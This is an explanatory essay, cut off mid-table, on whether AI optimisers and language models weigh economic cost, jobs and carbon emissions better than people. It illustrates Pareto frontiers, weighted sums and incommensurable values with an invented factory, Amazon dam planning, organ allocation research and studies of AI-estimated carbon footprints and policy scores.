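# Can AI systems weigh economic gain, jobs and environmental cost better than humans?

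## What it means to weigh cost, jobs and carbon emissions

Multi-criteria decision-making is the study of choices in which several aims conflict. It took shape in the early 1960s within operations research, the mathematical study of planning and management. A criterion is something people use to judge an option. For someone buying a car, the criteria might be price, comfort, safety and fuel use, and the cheapest car is rarely the safest. Business and public decisions involve similar conflicts, with more at stake. For example, a new production line may reduce both a product's price and the carbon dioxide emitted in making it, but put several hundred people out of work.

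AI systems now advise on such choices and in some settings make them. People disagree about whether these systems weigh the criteria better than humans do.

The argument for AI systems is that they can consider far more options and data than people can. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes combinatorial search, in which algorithms go through many possible sequences of actions or configurations of a complex object, such as a delivery schedule or a protein. No committee can examine as many options. Some philosophers extend the argument to moral judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a machine that would help people with moral decisions. *AI Moral Enhancement*, a critique of such proposals, quotes their description of humans as "suboptimal information processors". People under stress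 and short of time overlook relevant facts, judge inconsistently and fall into bias, while a machine can process enormous amounts of data.

One objection to this is that nobody can say exactly how much carbon a job is worth. If there is no right answer, comparing a million options instead of six doesn't bring anyone closer to it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a strong version of this objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A weight is a number that sets how much one unit of a criterion counts against one unit of another. On the paper's reading of Berlin, there are no correct weights for values such as liberty and equality, because they have no common measure. Machine learning systems usually assign weights anyway and add up the results, which on this view suppresses the conflict between the values arbitrarily.

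The claim and the objection could both be true, since the claim is about the number of options and the objection is about how much of one criterion to trade for another. A worked example makes it easier to see where each applies.

### An invented factory decision

The firm and all the figures in this example are invented. The firm makes 1 million units a year and has six options. Keep leaves the plant as it is, Automate replaces workers with cleaner machinery, Relocate moves most of the work elsewhere, Retrofit fits cleaner equipment and keeps all the workers, Compromise automates part of the plant, and Patch repairs the old machinery bit by bit.

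| Option (invented) | Cost per unit | Tonnes of CO2 a year | Local jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | €100 | 50,000 | 800 |
| Automate | €96 | 20,000 | 300 |
| Relocate | €80 | 70,000 | 50 |
| Retrofit | €112 | 25,000 | 800 |
| Compromise | €99 | 37,000 | 540 |
| Patch | €104 | 55,000 | 700 |

Keep is cheaper than Patch, emits less and employs more people, so anyone who wants those three things can rule out Patch, however much they care about each.

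The other five options are harder to rule out because each is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Relocate has the lowest cost, and Automate has the lowest emissions. Keep and Retrofit tie for the most jobs, but Keep costs less and Retrofit emits less. Only Automate and Relocate cost less than Compromise, and both employ fewer people. Together, the five Pareto-efficient options make up the Pareto frontier.

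Striking out Patch required no opinion about what a job is worth, but every further step requires one. Retrofit employs as many people as Keep and costs €12 more per unit, or €12 million a year. It saves 25,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, at €480 a tonne. Comparing Keep with Automate is harder, because Automate is better on both cost and emissions. A board that stays with Keep preserves 500 jobs and accepts an extra 60 tonnes of CO2 and €8,000 in costs per job every year. The table can't show whether that is too much. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about engineering design, where a Pareto frontier describes the possible compromises but choosing one requires a further model of somebody's preferences.

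Research on liver allocation already follows this division of labour. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel to reach a patient. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but the longer journey raises the risk to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies on historical US registry data and recorded outcomes including total deaths, differences in access between regions and transport distance. They plotted which policies were Pareto-efficient and left the choice among those to the policy community.

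### Incompatible values, incommensurable values and hard choices

Three different things can make the board's decision difficult, and they do not always occur together.

Values are incompatible when nobody can fully achieve all of them at once, so that getting more of one means giving up some of another. The invented firm cannot have both Relocate's €80 unit cost and Retrofit's 800 jobs. In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait*, Berlin (1996) wrote that if ultimate values are incompatible, then a perfect world combining them all "cannot be conceived, let alone exist". But incompatibility alone does not prevent calculation. A firm that accepts a higher energy bill in return for a lower wage bill also gives up some of one thing for another, but it can add the two bills because both are in euros.

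Incommensurable values have no common unit and no fixed rate of exchange. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* attributes a similar definition to the philosopher David Wiggins: two values are incommensurable if there is no general way in which they trade off across all the situations where they meet. Jobs and tonnes of CO2 are plausibly an example. Each lost job hurts a town with one large employer more than a city with plenty of vacancies, so a board that accepts 60 tonnes per job in one place has no obvious reason to use that figure in another.

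*Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2026) argues that putting a price in euros on both produces comparable numbers but does not show that the conversion is valid. Showing that the winning option is Pareto-efficient does not validate the conversion either. In the factory example, Retrofit beats Keep at any carbon price above €480 a tonne and loses to it at any price below. Both options are Pareto-efficient, so the board cannot use efficiency to decide which price is right.

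How serious this problem is depends on how strong the incommensurability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin describes three versions. In the weak version, values can't be quantified but still have a fixed order of importance. In the moderate version, there is no single scale or master principle, but people can still compare values case by case. In the radical version, no comparison is possible and the chooser can only take a leap, which Berlin sometimes called "plumping". According to the entry, the moderate version is consistent with everything Berlin wrote, but it is unclear whether he also held the radical one. Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, accused the philosopher John Gray of confusing the moderate and radical versions, since things that lack a precise common scale may still be compared qualitatively.

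For a factory, the moderate version of the objection about the worth of a job seems right. Nobody needs an exact rate to see that one job doesn't justify emitting 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. The objection therefore leaves a good deal of room for better and worse weighing. It also applies to the board as much as to any machine, because if there is no correct rate, the directors don't have it either.

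In a hard choice, neither option is better than the other, but the two are not equally good either. The standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career should settle the choice, but it would not.

Writers use "incommensurable" in different ways. The older encyclopedia entry kept the term for values such as liberty and equality, while the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry and Wang apply it to options. Whichever usage one adopts, people can often choose easily between options even when the values involved have no common measure. Apples and oranges differ in kind, as Wang points out, but a shopper may still clearly prefer one basket of fruit to another. Similarly, a board may have no exchange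 rate between jobs and carbon and still find many of its decisions easy.

### Four meanings of "better"

Someone who says that an AI system weighs cost, jobs and carbon better than the firm's directors may mean that it finds better options. If a search found a seventh plan with the same jobs and emissions as Compromise at a lower cost of €98 a unit, the new plan would be better for anyone who cares about cost at all, whatever they think a job is worth. The objection about exchange rates therefore doesn't apply to this kind of improvement. But the forecasts have to be accurate, because the plan would not improve on Compromise if its real cost turned out to be €105.

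Or they may mean that the system applies given weights more consistently. For example, the board might decide to count one local job as equal to 40 tonnes of CO2, and want the same rule followed at 200 similar plants. Keep's 500 extra jobs would then count for 20,000 tonnes. Automate saves 30,000 tonnes and is cheaper as well, so the rule favours Automate at every plant. A manager who knows the workforce may well keep the jobs at some plants and not at others. Giubilini and Savulescu had this failing in mind when they described their advisor as disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. But a consistent system also repeats any error in the rule. If the board meant 400 tonnes and somebody typed 40, the program will make the same mistake 200 times, and the manager who kept the jobs may have noticed something that the rule left out.

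A different standard is how closely the recommendation matches people's values. Giubilini and Savulescu also wanted this, so their advisor would work from each user's own principles instead of imposing one moral code on everybody. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* takes up the idea with a design that uses several language models. Matching people's values can conflict with consistency, because a perfectly consistent system will not reproduce the values of a person whose judgements waver. People's values also differ. The firm's shareholders, its workers and the people who live near the plant would probably rank the five efficient options differently, so a system that closely matches one group's values will match another's less well.

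Lastly, a better decision may be one that is right, or one that is legitimate, meaning that the people entitled to make it did so and can answer for it. *AI Moral Enhancement* rejects the idea of AI as an oracle that reliably gives the right answers to moral problems. It attributes moral improvement as we know it to people arguing with each other, connected by information technology. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025) reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would be ashamed if another big company had an AI chief executive before OpenAI did. Eight months later, according to The Next Web, he said that people do not really want an AI chief executive, because the world wants to know about the person responsible for a company's decisions. Altman was describing public taste, and he has products to sell, so his remark does not show that a human must be in charge. But it illustrates the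 concern with legitimacy, because his reason was about responsibility rather than how well a machine would decide.

Whether AI systems weigh better than humans may therefore depend on which meaning of "weigh" is used. A program could find the best plan and apply the board's weights without error but have no authority to close a plant, while the board could decide legitimately and still miss a plan that was better on every criterion.

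### Optimisers and language models

The answer also depends on the kind of AI. An optimiser searches for the option that scores best on one or more stated measures. It returns either a single winner, often chosen by weighted sum (each criterion is multiplied by its weight and the results are added), or the whole Pareto frontier. A language model is trained on text and answers questions and makes recommendations in words. It writes each reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from the probabilities it has learned for what comes next.

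An optimiser makes its trade-offs explicit, at least to anyone allowed to look at the score. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, whose planning software typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one number and takes the path that scores best. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgement about risk. An optimiser also optimises only the score it is given. If that score were unit cost alone, it would return Relocate for the invented factory, with 50 jobs and the highest emissions of the six options. Russell regards this dependence on the stated objective as the central weakness of the approach outside the laboratory, because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly.

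A language model can recommend Retrofit or Automate without anyone having written down how much weight to give each factor. Wang doubts that the model weighs anything. In his view it plays the part of a decision-maker, though it can still be a good advisor. Developers do make trade-offs between aims such as accuracy and harmlessness, but they do so during training, before anyone asks about a factory. As *The Specification Trap* argues, a written instruction to be helpful and harmless does not settle which should give way when they conflict, and the same would hold for an instruction to protect jobs and cut emissions.

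For a board about to act on a model's advice, what the firm would give up by following it matters more than whether the model truly weighs anything. Directors can find and dispute the number an optimiser uses to trade jobs against carbon. To learn a language model's rate, someone has to give it many slightly different choices and infer the rate from its answers.

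## Examining more options in greater depth

A board can compare the invented factory's six options on one sheet of paper. The case for using AI systems is stronger when there are too many options for anyone to list. Choosing dam sites in the Amazon basin is a well-documented example.

### Dams in the Amazon basin

In *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion* (2022), Flecker, Shi and colleagues counted 158 dams in operation or under construction in the Amazon basin and another 351 proposed. Each of the 509 sites either has a dam or doesn't, so there are 2^509 possible combinations, or about 10^153.

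The researchers compared combinations on generating capacity and five environmental criteria: disruption of the river's natural flow, connectivity of the river network, sediment carried downstream, threat to fish diversity, and greenhouse gases from reservoirs. A dam's location greatly affects all of these. Estimated emissions per unit of electricity vary more than a hundredfold between Amazon dams, and some reservoirs emit as much as fossil fuels would for the same energy.

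Flecker and colleagues used an optimiser to find the Pareto-efficient combinations of dams, and compared them with the dams that countries had built. The river network lost less than 10% of its connectivity between 1914, when the basin's first dam was built, and 2012. Three very large dams completed between 2012 and 2016 then increased fragmentation by nearly 40%. The researchers calculate that, with coordinated planning, the same countries could have had up to four times as much hydropower with no greater loss of connectivity than today.

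The factor of four applies only to capacity and connectivity. Plans that do best on connectivity include many dams high in the Andes, because a dam there cuts off only a short stretch of river. But Andean rivers supply most of the nutrient-rich sediment that keeps the floodplains productive, so the same dams do badly on sediment. On flow and the other criteria, the existing dams are much closer to the best achievable result. A planner who cared about all five environmental criteria could not have achieved the full fourfold gain.

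The loss also came partly from how governments plan hydropower, not just from poor human calculation. They mostly plan nationally, and nobody had the authority to plan for the whole basin. Flecker and colleagues ran the optimiser separately for each country, with every country developing half of its proposed capacity as well as it could. The resulting dams would trap substantially more sediment than those in a plan for the whole basin. So even if all the countries used the same excellent software, they could still do worse than they would by cooperating.

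Even so, a basin authority with full powers could not have compared 10^153 combinations without an optimiser. No committee could search a set that large, so the only question is how a computer does it.

### How the algorithm computes the frontier

A computer can't check every combination either. At a billion billion combinations a second, it would need about 10^135 seconds. A group around Carla Gomes at Cornell University developed the method that makes the problem manageable. *Efficiently Approximating the Pareto Frontier* (Wu, Gomes-Selman and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, and *Boosting Efficiency for Computing the Pareto Frontier on Tree Structured Networks* (Gomes-Selman, Shi and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster version. It relies on a river branching like a tree, with its mouth as the root.

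1. The researchers simplify the map. Each stretch of river without a possible dam site inside it becomes one point, and each possible dam site becomes a link between two points. Every point has its own figures, such as the length of the stretch and the sediment that enters there.
2. They specify what a dam does to each criterion. For connectivity, a dam cuts off everything upstream. For sediment, it lets a fixed percentage through. For energy, the program simply adds up the output of the dams.
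3. The program starts at the headwaters and works towards the mouth. Where two branches meet, it combines each remaining plan for one branch with each remaining plan for the other, and with the four ways of building or not building the two dams at the junction.
4. It then deletes every dominated plan (one that is not Pareto-efficient at that junction), just as the board struck out Patch. Only the survivors go on to the next junction downstream.
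5. When too many plans survive, the program rounds their values so that nearly identical plans merge into one.

The program can delete dominated plans for a tributary before it has processed the rest of the river without losing any efficient plan for the whole river. If a plan for the whole river contains a dominated plan for one tributary, replacing that part with the plan that dominates it leaves the rest of the river unchanged, and the total on each criterion stays the same or improves. Wu and colleagues prove that every efficient plan at a junction combines efficient plans for its branches.

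Discarding plans on each branch first greatly reduces the number of combinations the program has to examine. For example, if two branches meet at a junction, and each has ten possible dam sites upstream and one at the junction, the 22 sites allow about 4.2 million combinations. If only 20 plans have survived on each branch, the program has to examine 20 × 20 × 4, or 1,600, because there are four ways to build or not build the two dams at the junction.

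The rounding in step 5 is necessary because the number of survivors can itself grow exponentially. The program rounds values down to multiples of a chosen increment, whose size controls the error. If the user sets a tolerance of 10%, then for every plan on the true frontier, the program returns one that scores at least 90% as high on every criterion (with criteria expressed so that more is better). Most earlier methods searched by rules of thumb and gave no such guarantee. The guarantee covers only the search, so if the sediment figure for a tributary is wrong, the program will find plans within 10% of the wrong frontier.

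Step 4 took most of the computing time because a simple program compares large numbers of plans with each other. Gomes-Selman and colleagues sort the plans first. With two criteria, their program ranks the plans from best to worst on the first criterion, then goes down the list and keeps a plan only if it does better on the second criterion than the last plan kept. With more criteria, it splits the list in half, prunes each half separately, and then checks the remaining plans in the worse half against those in the better half. In practice, this made pruning 100 to 1,000 times faster.

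Flecker and colleagues describe the method as artificial intelligence, although the program follows a fixed procedure and learns nothing from data. The procedure also relies on how neatly a river breaks up into parts, and other planning problems may not break up as neatly. Röglin and Stuck (2025) explain that the running time of many algorithms of this kind depends on the size of the frontier and of the smaller frontiers computed along the way. For some problems, such as designing the cheapest network to connect a set of points when there are several kinds of cost, nobody knows an algorithm with even that property.

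### Why a frontier is not a decision

The program can return an enormous set of plans. The two algorithm papers report the following results for the whole Amazon basin. The three-criteria runs covered energy, connectivity and earthquake risk, and the four-criteria runs also covered sediment.

| Criteria | Tolerance | Plans returned | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1,976 | 1 minute |
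| 3 | 10% | 19,955 | 1.7 hours |
| 4 | 25% | 23,019 | 6.5 minutes |
| 4 | 10% | 491,578 | under 6 hours |
| 4 | 5% | 2,193,314 | 5 days |

The times for three and four criteria come from different versions of the program, so they are not directly comparable. But at a tolerance of 10%, adding a fourth criterion multiplied the number of plans by about 25. A committee that spent one minute on each of the 491,578 plans would need about four years of full-time work.

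Random options show why this happens. Suppose *n* options have scores on *d* criteria, and that the scores are independent and never tie. With one criterion, exactly one option is best. With two, rank the options from best to worst on the first criterion. An option is efficient only if its second score beats that of every option ranked above it. The option in place *k* has a 1 in *k* chance of doing so. The average number of efficient options is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*, which is close to ln *n*, the natural logarithm of *n*.

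With three or more criteria the same reasoning applies, except that the option in place *k* now has to avoid being dominated on all the remaining criteria by the options above it. Working through this one criterion at a time gives a leading term of

(ln *n*)^(*d*−1) / (*d*−1)!

For a million options, the formula gives about 14 efficient ones with two criteria, 95 with three and 4,200 with six. Including the smaller terms it leaves out raises the average for six criteria to about 5,600. A diligent committee could therefore read the whole list of efficient options with three criteria, but not with six.

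Real criteria are rarely independent. The frontier is shorter than the formula predicts if two criteria usually go together, as fuel use and carbon emissions do, and longer if they conflict. Criteria often conflict in the Amazon, where Flecker and colleagues found that about 60% of the proposed dams appear in every efficient plan for some environmental criteria but in none for others.

The choice of dams can look much more settled when only two criteria are compared. In a late-breaking abstract from *Evo 2025*, Puzzoli (2025) compared Amazon dams on energy and carbon emissions and found a stable core of efficient dams and a stable group of inefficient ones. But when Flecker and colleagues considered capacity and all five environmental criteria together, few dams appeared frequently in efficient plans. A dam may therefore look like an obvious choice only because the comparison was limited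 to energy and carbon.

The same thing can happen at the invented factory. The board ruled out Patch because Keep beats it on all three criteria. If the board adds workplace accidents as a fourth criterion, and repairing the old machinery prevents some, Patch becomes better than Keep on that criterion. No other option dominates Patch, so it returns to the frontier. Adding a criterion can bring options back to the frontier but normally doesn't remove any.

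Setting a target for one criterion shortens the list of plans. If the Amazon countries wanted 80 gigawatts of capacity, they would have about 30 efficient plans to consider. Flecker and colleagues stress that these plans differ widely on individual environmental criteria, and that the choice may depend on the values of society and its decision-makers. They also built an interactive display, because people cannot picture a frontier in six dimensions.

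Flecker and colleagues recommend using the method as a "first filter" that removes especially harmful dams before local people and governments discuss the rest. That seems sensible, because the case for removing a dam that does badly on nearly everything is much less open to dispute than the case for preferring one of the 30 remaining plans.

### Livers and lungs

The same division between searching for options and choosing among them has shaped American organ allocation, where the results went to a body that could act on them. Wang used the liver study as an example of researchers leaving the final choice to the policy community. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, the study's companion site by Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, describes how they tested seven kinds of rule on records of patients and donated livers from 2010 and 2011. They ran each version 20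 times and averaged the results.

Some of the rules divide the country into districts, while others draw circles around the donor's hospital. One kind ranks patients by a score for how sick they are, minus a penalty that grows with their distance from the donor. With no penalty, a liver goes to the sickest compatible patient anywhere in the country. A larger penalty keeps more livers close to the donor. The computer can simulate the deaths and journeys under any penalty, but somebody has to choose how large the penalty should be.

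Members of the same group later helped redesign the national rules for allocating lungs. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe how committees used to propose a rule, wait for a simulation, discuss the results and try again, which could take months or years. The redesign of kidney allocation took a decade, in which the committees simulated well over 30 options, whereas the liver researchers had simulated hundreds.

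Each lung transplant candidate receives a single score. It combines expected survival with and without a transplant, distance from the donor, how hard the patient is to match, and extra points for children and previous organ donors. There was broad agreement about what to include, and most of the argument was about how much each part should count. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to imitate the slow simulator and predict a rule's consequences much faster. Committee members could then state the outcomes they wanted and find out almost at once which scoring rule came closest. The committee proposed a rule, which went through public comment and a vote by the board of the national transplant network. The rule has governed lung allocation since 9 March 2023.

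It is a good example of a machine improving a human decision without taking it over. The size of the improvement is less clear. Papalexopoulos and colleagues predicted that deaths on the waiting list would fall by about 20%, or 62 a year. An independent simulation by the national transplant registry predicted a fall of 40%, or 87 a year. The two simulations also imply different numbers of deaths under the old rules, roughly 310 a year in the first and 220 in the second. The new policy does better in both, but a committee weighing lives saved against longer journeys would have seen a quite different trade-off depending on which simulation it used.

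### Predicting what one option will do

Finding the best option requires good forecasts of what each one would do. A board choosing between plans for a factory, for example, needs to know how much each plan would cost, how many people it would employ and how much carbon dioxide it would emit. If each forecast takes an expert several weeks, the firm will commission only a few. Faster forecasts would let it examine more options, each in more detail.

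Analysts usually estimate a product's carbon footprint with a life cycle assessment. They list the materials, components and processes behind the product, multiply the amount of each by an emission factor (such as the greenhouse gases released per kilogram or kilowatt-hour) and add up the results. For electronics, much of the information is missing or confidential, and collecting it takes weeks or months.

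Zhang, Schulz and Iyer (2025), in *Sustainability assessment using multimodal AI agents*, built a system that needs only a product's name. It uses two AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can run searches and use other software. One agent lists the components an assessment should cover and checks for gaps. The other takes the role of the engineers and suppliers an analyst would normally consult, and searches for specifications and photographs of dismantled devices in sources such as US government filings and repair websites. Image-recognition software then finds the circuit board, identifies its components and estimates their size. The agents repeat the exchange until the list is complete, and the system multiplies each entry by its emission factor in the usual way.

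Collecting the data took under a minute. For iPhones, the estimates differed from the figures in Apple's environmental reports by an average of 18%. For seven kinds of product that the researchers had not used during development, the totals differed from the reported values by 5% to 19%. Human experts do not agree with each other much more closely. Zhang and colleagues cite error margins for expert assessments of 20% to a factor of three.

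They also compared how well the system and people estimate missing emission factors. When a database has no entry for a material or process, an analyst normally picks the closest match. The specialists could use search engines and language models, but were still wrong by an average of 144%. The new method, which averages several similar entries and gives more weight to closer matches, cut the error to 24%. This is the clearest result in favour of machines at the forecasting stage, because the system and the specialists attempted the same task and the researchers could measure the error.

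The results have limits that matter for a board. The system estimates the emissions from producing a device but not from its use and disposal. Production accounts for 50% to 82% of lifetime emissions across the types of device that Zhang and colleagues mention, so the estimate can leave out as much as half of the total. The researchers also tested most of the estimates against companies' own published figures. Companies differ in what they include in an assessment and what they assume, so an estimate can closely match a company's figure and share its mistakes.

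An error of 19% could affect the board's choice for the invented factory. Keep's true emissions could be as high as 59,500 tonnes a year, above the 55,000 listed for Patch, so the board could not be sure of ruling Patch out. That risk is probably small. Both options use the same old machinery, so an error in one figure is likely to appear in the other. But Automate and Retrofit use different new equipment, so their errors may differ. Automate's 20,000 tonnes could be 23,800 and Retrofit's 25,000 could be 20,250, which would reverse their order. In that case, a board that chose Automate over Retrofit to reduce emissions would give up jobs without getting the reduction.

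Many effects have no emission factor or comparable figure. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, asked whether a language model could estimate these effects. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, descriptions of 13 policies that towns and counties consider, such as safer streets, green roofs and congestion charges. The model scored each policy from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria, two on climate change and nine on quality of life, including health, convenience, appearance and the local economy. The researchers then ranked the policies with a standard formula that gave every criterion equal weight.

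For comparison, members of the research team read about policies and then scored them on the nine quality-of-life criteria. Eleven policies appeared in both exercises. The same four ranked highest in each, with only first and second place swapped. Bina and colleagues describe the overall agreement as rough but decent. The rank correlation between the two published rankings is about 0.74, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

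That figure overstates how closely GPT-4 matched the human panel, however. All the agreement comes from both rankings placing the same four policies above the other seven. Among those seven, the correlation between the two rankings is zero. Schemes to rescue unsold food, for example, came fifth in the human exercise and tenth in the model's. Ranking the policies on quality of life alone, with the same formula for both sets of scores, lowers the overall correlation to about 0.63, so the two additional climate criteria do not explain the difference. GPT-4 could pick out the policies that most people involved thought good, but a town choosing between the others could learn little from its scores about what the human panel thought.

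It is also unclear who was right when GPT-4 and the human scorers disagreed. The humans were mostly students, with a few academics, and Bina and colleagues call them well informed but not expert. Nobody checked either set of scores against results from a town that had adopted the policies. Some of GPT-4's answers were also odd. It gave a ban on petrol leaf blowers 6 out of 10 for helping a town adapt to climate change and only 4 to 5 for reducing emissions, even though it said the ban was mainly a way to cut them.

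Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and may well give better answers, but the problem of checking those answers would remain. An estimate of a phone's carbon footprint can at least be compared with a published figure. There is usually no such figure for a street scheme's effect on community life, so it is hard to tell whether a confident score is a good one. Bina and colleagues recommend using the scores as a first draft for people to discuss and revise, and their results don't support much more than that.

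### What the figures leave out

Flecker and colleagues limited the dam study's five environmental criteria to ones they could estimate at every existing and proposed site, rather than choosing the five that matter most. An optimiser needs data for every site, since it can't compare two plans on flooding if it has flood data for only one of them. But this means that the availability of data partly determines which environmental effects the optimiser considers.

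Ecuador's proposed dams show the effect. They do well in the basin-wide analysis because most are high in the Andes, where they would cut off short stretches of river, produce relatively little greenhouse gas and stand beyond the range of many fish species. Flecker and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis leaves out earthquake risk and the cost of sending electricity over long distances, either of which could make these dams much less attractive. The earlier algorithm papers included earthquake risk, so the method can handle it, but it was not among the criteria used to find the plans that looked best for the environment.

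Even when a criterion is included, somebody has to turn it into a number. Wu and colleagues calculated earthquake risk from the size of a dam and the risk level of its location. Under their formula, a dam in a high-risk area counts ten times as much as an identical dam in a medium-risk area. That factor of ten may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about how bad different risks are, and the optimiser uses it as if it were a fact about the river.

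The area compared also affects which projects look efficient. When Flecker and colleagues compared plans for only the Tapajós, an eastern tributary that carries little sediment, 70 of its 144 proposed dams appeared in at least half of the efficient plans for energy and sediment. When they compared plans for the whole Amazon basin, 142 of the 144 did, because the alternatives now included dams on muddy Andean rivers. A firm might see the same effect if it compared options for one plant and then for all its plants together.

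Human planners also leave things out, often more than AI systems do. According to Flecker and colleagues, energy and economics have traditionally determined which dams go ahead, and environmental effects are considered only later, when individual projects are licensed. An optimiser with five environmental criteria considers much more. The liver allocation rules that the US transplant network introduced in February 2020 use circles of fixed size around the donor's hospital, and critics objected that this ignores population. *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists* points out that a circle of 150 nautical miles around Philadelphia takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, while the same circle around Salt Lake City is mostly thinly populated. Bertsimas and colleagues had used a computer to simulate an option that took account of such differences by adjusting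 the circles to the number of waiting patients.

For the invented factory, the most important omissions probably concern jobs. The table lists 800 for Keep and 300 for Automate, but it omits the wages, how safe and secure the jobs are, how long they will last, and whether the 300 at Automate need skills that the present workers lack. If Keep's old machinery wears out in four years and the plant then closes, its 800 jobs are worth much less than they appear. Losing 500 jobs would also do less harm if the workers were retiring slightly early than if they were in their forties with mortgages in a town where nobody else is hiring.

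A manager who has worked at the plant for years may know all this without having written any of it down. He may also think mainly of the people he knows and forget those who live downwind of the chimney. A language model could prompt the board to ask about pay, duration and who would lose out for every option, but it could supply the answers only if someone had recorded them.

The board could add the missing information as further criteria, such as the quality of the jobs, how long they last and how hard the losses fall on the people affected. With cost, emissions and the number of jobs, that would make six criteria, and a million random options would then produce about 4,200 efficient plans instead of 95. A firm that wanted a list short enough to read might do better to search on the original three criteria and ask about the rest before choosing, although it could then miss a plan whose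 main advantage was better or longer-lasting work.

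## Turning several values into one score

After a search has narrowed the list to efficient options, somebody still has to choose one. A common way of handing that choice to a program is the weighted sum. Once it has a weight for each criterion, the program can rank six options or six million in the same way. For the invented factory, the score is

score = yearly cost + *p* × tonnes of CO2 − *j* × local jobs

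Here *p* is the number of euros the board counts against each tonne, and *j* is the number of euros a year it counts in favour of each job. The lowest score is best. The firm makes 1 million units a year, so a unit cost of €100 means a yearly cost of €100 million. People have to get *p* and *j* from market prices, surveys or their own judgement.

### The same facts with different weights

If the board sets *p* at €100 and *j* at €10,000, Keep's emissions add €5 million to its cost and its jobs subtract €8 million, for a score of €97 million. Relocate starts from a lower cost of €80 million. Its emissions add €7 million and its 50 jobs subtract only €0.5 million, so it wins with a score of €86.5 million, though different weights can change which option wins.

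| Weights (invented) | Keep | Automate | Relocate | Retrofit | Compromise | Patch | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 100, *j* = 10,000 | 97 | 95 | 86.5 | 106.5 | 97.3 | 102.5 | Relocate |
| *p* = 200, *j* = 30,000 | 86 | 91 | 92.5 | 93 | 90.2 | 94 | Keep |
| *p* = 400, *j* = 20,000 | 104 | 98 | 107 | 106 | 103 | 112 | Automate |
| *p* = 600, *j* = 40,000 | 98 | 96 | 120 | 95 | 99.6 | 109 | Retrofit |

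(Scores in millions of euros a year; lower is better.)

Four boards could use the same forecasts and formula, make no arithmetic mistakes, and choose four different options for the plant. Some of the results are also close. In the last row, Retrofit beats Automate by €1 million, and lowering *j* from €40,000 to €37,000 would reverse their order. A program can calculate that margin exactly, but this is little help if the board can't say whether a job is worth €40,000 or €37,000.

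A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain on one criterion offset any loss on another. In the first row, Relocate costs €20 million less than Keep but eliminates 750 jobs and emits 20,000 more tonnes. At those weights, the two losses together count for only €9.5 million. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this property in the training of language models, where a high score for helpfulness can hide a severe violation of safety. Whether it is a fault depends on the criteria. Most people accept that a firm may trade some jobs for some savings, but fewer would accept that a large enough saving makes up for breaking the law.

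### An efficient option that no weights select

Compromise doesn't win in any row of the table, and trying more weights would not help. To see why, take the average of Keep and Automate, which is a cost of €98 million, 35,000 tonnes and 550 jobs. Compromise costs €99 million, emits 37,000 tonnes and employs 540 people. Its score is therefore worse than the average of the other two scores by

€1 million + 2,000*p* + 10*j*

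This amount is positive unless the board thinks that jobs are bad or emissions are good. Keep and Automate can't both score below their average, so at least one of them always scores higher than Compromise. This is true even of the cheaper version of Compromise described earlier, at €98 a unit, which would still score 2,000*p* + 10*j* below the average.

Compromise is nevertheless Pareto-efficient, because the average of Keep and Automate isn't on the list and neither of them beats Compromise on all three criteria. A graph with two criteria shows why a weighted sum can never pick such an option. Choosing by weighted sum is like sliding a ruler towards the options until it touches one, and changing the weights tilts the ruler. If an option sits in a dent between two others, the ruler always touches one of its neighbours first. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues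 (2021) make the same point about AI systems, that no linear weighting favours options in the concave parts, or dents, of a frontier.

Even if a board had its software pick the winner under thousands of different weights, the software would therefore never pick Compromise. The dam planners avoided this problem because their program compared plans directly and discarded only those that another plan beat.

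Excluding Compromise is sometimes correct, though. Suppose the firm had two identical plants. Choosing Keep at one and Automate at the other would cost €196 million, emit 70,000 tonnes and employ 1,100 people. Choosing Compromise at both would cost €198 million, emit 74,000 tonnes and employ 1,080. A board that cared only about the totals should prefer the combination of Keep and Automate. With one plant, the firm could match that combination's average results only by tossing a coin between the two options, and the town would end up with either 800 jobs or 300, not the average of 550. The case for Compromise is strongest when the board makes the decision only once and wants to avoid a very bad result on any criterion.

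A different rule picks Compromise for that reason. It selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. On each criterion, the best option has a shortfall of 0, the worst has a shortfall of 1, and the others are placed in proportion between them. The Keep option costs €20 million more than the cheapest option, out of a full range of €32 million, so its shortfall on cost is 0.63. Patch is missing from the table because Keep beats it on every criterion.

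| Option (invented) | Cost | CO2 | Jobs | Largest shortfall | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
| Automate | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Relocate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
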